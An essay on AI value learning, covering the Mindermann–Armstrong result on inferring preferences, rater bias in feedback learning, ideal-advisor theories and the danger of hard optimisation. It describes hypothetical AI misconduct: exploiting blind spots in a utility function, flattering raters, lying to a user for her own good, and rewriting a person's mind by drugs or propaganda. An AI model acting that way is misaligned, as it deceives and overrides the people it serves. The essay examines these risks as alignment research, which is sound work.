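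This scheme is in some ways a rival to iterated refinement. Armstrong wants a summary of the person as they are now, so he keeps the questions short, because a person's values may drift if they reflect for a very long time. The summary would leave out preferences that rest on factual mistakes, but if Edith is selfish or bigoted, her utility function will reflect that.

### Telling values from mistakes

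Leaving out the mistakes is harder than it sounds. Edith has a button to call for help, and she keeps it in a drawer. An AI could know exactly what she would do in every possible situation and still have several explanations to choose from:

| What Edith wants | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| To be rid of the button | Sensibly | Leaving it in the drawer |
| To have help if she falls | She forgets the button | Reminding her |
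| Nothing | By fixed habit | Nothing |
| To wear the button | By always doing the opposite of what would get her what she wants | Putting it round her neck |

All of them predict the same behaviour, so further observation cannot rule any of them out. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), prove this in general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. If π is everything the person would do, an explanation fits whenever:

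p(R) = π

For any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R, because a planner can ignore R and always produce π. An AI that picks a planner and reward function only because together they produce the observed behaviour cannot rule out a loss at least half as great as the worst possible one.

The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit, does not work here. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Edith's behaviour is a billion bits long. The explanation that she wants nothing and acts by habit needs that program and almost nothing else, and so does the explanation that she wants exactly whatever she does. A realistic account has to add a great deal about her biases, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what she would pay for chocolate, and why it changes what she would pay for wine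 by less. The most dangerous alternative puts a minus sign in front of both her true values and her true planner, which leaves her behaviour the same and makes the description only a few symbols longer.

Mindermann and Armstrong argue only informally that the realistic account is more complicated, and they label the claim a conjecture. The result about the minus signs does not depend on it. In an appendix to the longer version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, they add that penalising slow programs as well as long ones would not help.

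### What extra assumptions can do

People nevertheless regularly work out what others want, and often agree about it. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions, because nobody could learn them from behaviour alone, and they think an AI will need some too.

One is the rule that Demski criticised, under which people usually choose the better option. It is usually written so that the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × U), where U is the option's value and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better one. Suppose Edith wears her button one day in ten, and β is 1. The value of wearing it minus the value of leaving it in the drawer is then the natural logarithm of 1/9, or about −2.2. The AI concludes that she would rather not wear it, which is wrong if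 she simply forgets.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming instead that people make good use of limited time, attention and memory, which they say may get around the theorem. This assumption predicts particular kinds of mistake, such as forgetting things, and gives more weight to decisions made after longer thought. If Edith takes the button out whenever she has had a quiet morning to think about her day, the AI can infer that she wants it. Mindermann and Armstrong had considered similar ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply. They also objected that calling a bias sensible because it suited our ancestors' environment treats evolution's goals as ours.

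Designers can look inside a perfect simulation, which gives them information that behaviour alone does not. In another appendix, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She holds a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger, and she decides to call. She may want his money and expect to win, judging by the cards. Or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him with a big win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. She calls either way, but the programs behind her decision would differ. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is high, while the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is low.

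Reading the program settles the matter only if its labels mean what they appear to mean. A brain has no labels, so someone would have to establish which pattern of activity represents "chance of winning". Reading the program also helps only in schemes that model the brain, because a model that has only learned to reproduce Edith's answers may arrive at them in a different way than she does.

### Whether people can correct themselves

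The obvious way to find out why the button is in the drawer is to ask Edith. She might say, "I keep forgetting it", and most of us would believe her. The refinement schemes rely on such answers, assuming that what she calls a mistake after enough thought is a mistake. This assumption is normative and fairly attractive, and the theorem does not count against it.

People's judgements of their own errors can depend on where they grew up, what they have just heard and how the question is put to them, which makes relying on those judgements less attractive. Mindermann and Armstrong cite experiments with the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people depart from expected utility. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of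 the same behaviour. People are also partly blind to their own biases.

Yudkowsky has argued that learning from human feedback copies such faults by design. Human raters make regular, predictable errors, so the best possible predictor of their ratings will predict the errors too. Suppose Edith always rates confident writing two points too high. If plan A deserves a 7 and is written hesitantly, and plan B deserves a 6 and is written confidently, a perfect predictor of her ratings will give A a 7 and B an 8. Another thousand ratings from Edith would only confirm these scores, because they correctly predict how she rates. In Yudkowsky's view, an AI that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised such ratings would kill the people who gave them.

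This kind of error is common. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, note that raters who lack expertise judge answers by fluency, confidence and length, and that people reward agreement more reliably than correction. One could hope that a model would learn what people were trying to express and ignore their errors, but a critic replied that this would depend on the model's own tendencies, because the data favour the errors.

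Refinement handles some of these errors better. If one simulated Edith notices that she overrates confident writers, she can tell the others, and they can mark plan B down. This works for any fault she would admit once somebody pointed it out, but not for faults she would keep defending. Suppose that after many rounds she still thinks a stranger's pain matters less than a neighbour's. That might be a bias she can't see past, or it might be what she values, and even a perfect simulation of her would not show which it is.

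### Advice from an ideal self

Philosophers have long debated a closely related idea. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (2009) defines values as whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions. Lewis points out that this leaves several questions open, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. The designers of a refinement scheme have to answer these two when they choose whom to simulate and in what surroundings.

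*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, co-written by the forum user crazy88, traces the idea back to Henry Sidgwick in 1874 and compares it with Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. The simplest version holds that what is good for you is whatever you would want if you knew everything. But someone who wants to see a film has a reason to look up when it starts, and would have no such reason if they knew everything. Later versions therefore ask what your fully informed self would advise you to do.

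A comment below the essay describes how an AI might do this. In its example, someone is about to drink bleach, believing it is water. The AI builds a model of how they decide, replaces their beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. The modelled person now asks for water. The comment concedes that real human decisions are too messy for beliefs to be replaced this neatly. The method also assumes that the AI already knows which parts of the model are beliefs and which are values.

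Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. One difficulty is that Edith's fully informed self would change over time, so she would have many ideal advisers, who may disagree. Another is that she may have to live some lives to judge them, and living one can change how she judges the next. A year in the care home might teach her to enjoy company so much that her own house seems lonely, while a year alone might make company feel like an intrusion.

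Edith could forget each life before starting the next and then recover all the memories at once. Sobel doubts this would help. Remembering a quiet life from the point of view of someone who has lived a hundred others is very different from living it, and the process might drive her mad. An adviser who has known the best possible lives might also decide that the real Edith is better off dead, much as people who suffer brain damage may judge their present life harshly because they remember their old one.

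The essay on coherent extrapolated volition responds by proposing a parliament. Designers simulate many Ediths, each developing along a different path, and let them vote and trade. No single Edith has to live every life, and the votes combine the conflicting voices. The essay admits that no member could compare all the lives, that the result depends on which Ediths are included, and that the "better off dead" objection may still apply. It argues that an AI can tolerate more error than a philosopher can, because the AI needs to learn only roughly what Edith values, whereas a definition of value has to be right in every case. This is a fair reply if the AI gives advice, but it is weaker if the AI maximises whatever the parliament decides.

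### When the ideal self is a stranger

Connie Rosati, another philosopher, doubted that an ideal adviser would have the right to speak for the person it advises. According to Norlin (1995), in a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, she argued that to understand all of a person's options, the adviser might need feelings that the person lacks, and the person may not care what someone with those feelings would want. A person who hates chocolate has no reason to order it just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would. Rosati also argued that an adviser able to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of indifference would need to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own from which to form a preference.

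Norlin replies that she has not shown such an adviser to be impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only to advisers who know everything, and that she might accept one who knows as much as the person is capable of knowing. This distinction matters for the choice of scheme because a simulated Edith who spends an ordinary day reading her notes is still recognisably Edith, while one who has spent a million years with an unlimited computer may not be.

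The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the worry by imagining an enhanced version of himself whose brain is the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, in which patterns of light bounce between tiny machines and compute something he cannot understand. The computation is not conscious, and the closest comparison is abstract jazz. He could have a world of happy puppies instead, but his enhanced self warns that this would be a terrible mistake. Under the theory, he ought to defer to his enhanced self, but he cannot tell whether it has seen something precious or has lost touch with everything he cares about.

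If an AI's goal were written in a particular place in its code, its designers could make the AI more intelligent and check that the goal had stayed the same. Human values are not stored like that. The idealising process is supposed to determine what those values are, so nobody can use them to check the process. Carlsmith considers a novel that turns every reader into an egoist without containing any falsehoods. An altruist would call this change brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards.

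Letting people choose their own process of reflection does not remove the difficulty. They may be as undecided about how to reflect as they are about everything else, or choose a method that locks in their present errors. Asking what process their ideal selves would choose is circular, because the process determines what those selves are like. It also admits too many processes, since even a bad one can produce people who endorse it. For example, someone brainwashed into loving paperclips may well approve of the brainwashing.

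Carlsmith allows that many idealisation processes might lead to the same place, or at least agree on a lot. Suppose designers idealise Edith in 100 reasonable ways, and 99 of the resulting selves object to sedating her while 52 would have her stay at home. Her values on sedation are then clear enough for an AI to act on, but the narrow majority for staying at home could easily disappear with a slightly different set of processes. Carlsmith concludes that ideal selves are advisers people can choose to listen to, and that some of the choosing is left to the person who exists now. A commenter added that the risk of betting on agreement depends on the person. Someone with few settled convictions has little to lose by deferring to an ideal self, but someone who already cares deeply about something may find that the process has discarded it.

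### What a strong search finds

Suppose the process gets past all this and produces a utility function that is right about nearly every outcome. An AI that searches hard enough will find the exceptions. Imagine a huge collection of plans for Edith's care. One in 1,000 is excellent and scores 9. One in 100,000 is terrible but exploits a blind spot in the utility function, and scores 10. The rest are ordinary and score less than 9. The AI draws some plans at random and picks the one with the highest score:

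| Plans examined | Picks an excellent plan | Picks a terrible plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | less than 0.01% | more than 99.99% |

More searching helps at first because it finds excellent plans, but after that it mostly finds plans that only look excellent. The utility function is equally accurate in every row, so testing its accuracy on ordinary plans would not reveal this problem.

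The AI may also find it easier to change Edith than to serve her. In their appendix on overriding people's preferences, Mindermann and Armstrong consider an AI that can replace a person's behaviour through propaganda, drugs or brain surgery, for example. Suppose Edith could score 8 points by her own values but scores only 6 because she is forgetful. An AI that maximises those values gains 2 points by turning her into someone who pursues them flawlessly. Edith would probably be horrified, but the AI will take that into account only if her utility function includes the wish to remain in charge of her own mind. The paper's mathematics has no term for this wish.

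One remedy is for the AI to stay uncertain about the utility function. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Edith does not mind cameras and a 10 per cent chance that she hates them. Filling the house with cameras scores 10 if she doesn't mind and −100 if she hates them, for an average of −1. A plan without cameras scores 8 either way, so the AI chooses that. This protects only against mistakes that the AI has thought of. If none of its candidate utility functions mentions privacy, it will confidently install the cameras. Armstrong notes that researchers disagree about whether properly accounting for uncertainty is enough to make maximising safe.

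Other remedies keep the AI away from unfamiliar outcomes. Armstrong would give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, where people's concepts may no longer apply, and might have a final judge inspect the finished utility function. Quantilizers limit how hard the AI searches by choosing at random from the best fraction of a trusted set. In the example above, choosing from the top 1 per cent would give a terrible plan only once in 1,000 attempts, but an excellent one only about once in ten.

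Kazeev and Phan would judge an AI by results instead of approval wherever possible. They would judge a treatment by whether it improves Edith's health, because an AI could win her approval through flattery without making her healthier. They warn that an AI that pursues only results may learn to lie to her for her own good, for example by exaggerating a drug's benefits so that she remembers to take it. They therefore require the AI to be honest, whatever the benefit of lying. Their proposal still relies on the user's goals to determine which results count. It could stop an AI from deceiving Edith about whether a treatment works, but it could not determine whether she would prefer a longer life or more freedom.

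Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace the single utility function with standards that suit an AI's role, such as those of a good assistant. The AI would learn numerical rewards only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. Edith's assistant could then compare train times and ticket prices for her visit to the care home without knowing how many years of her life the house is worth.
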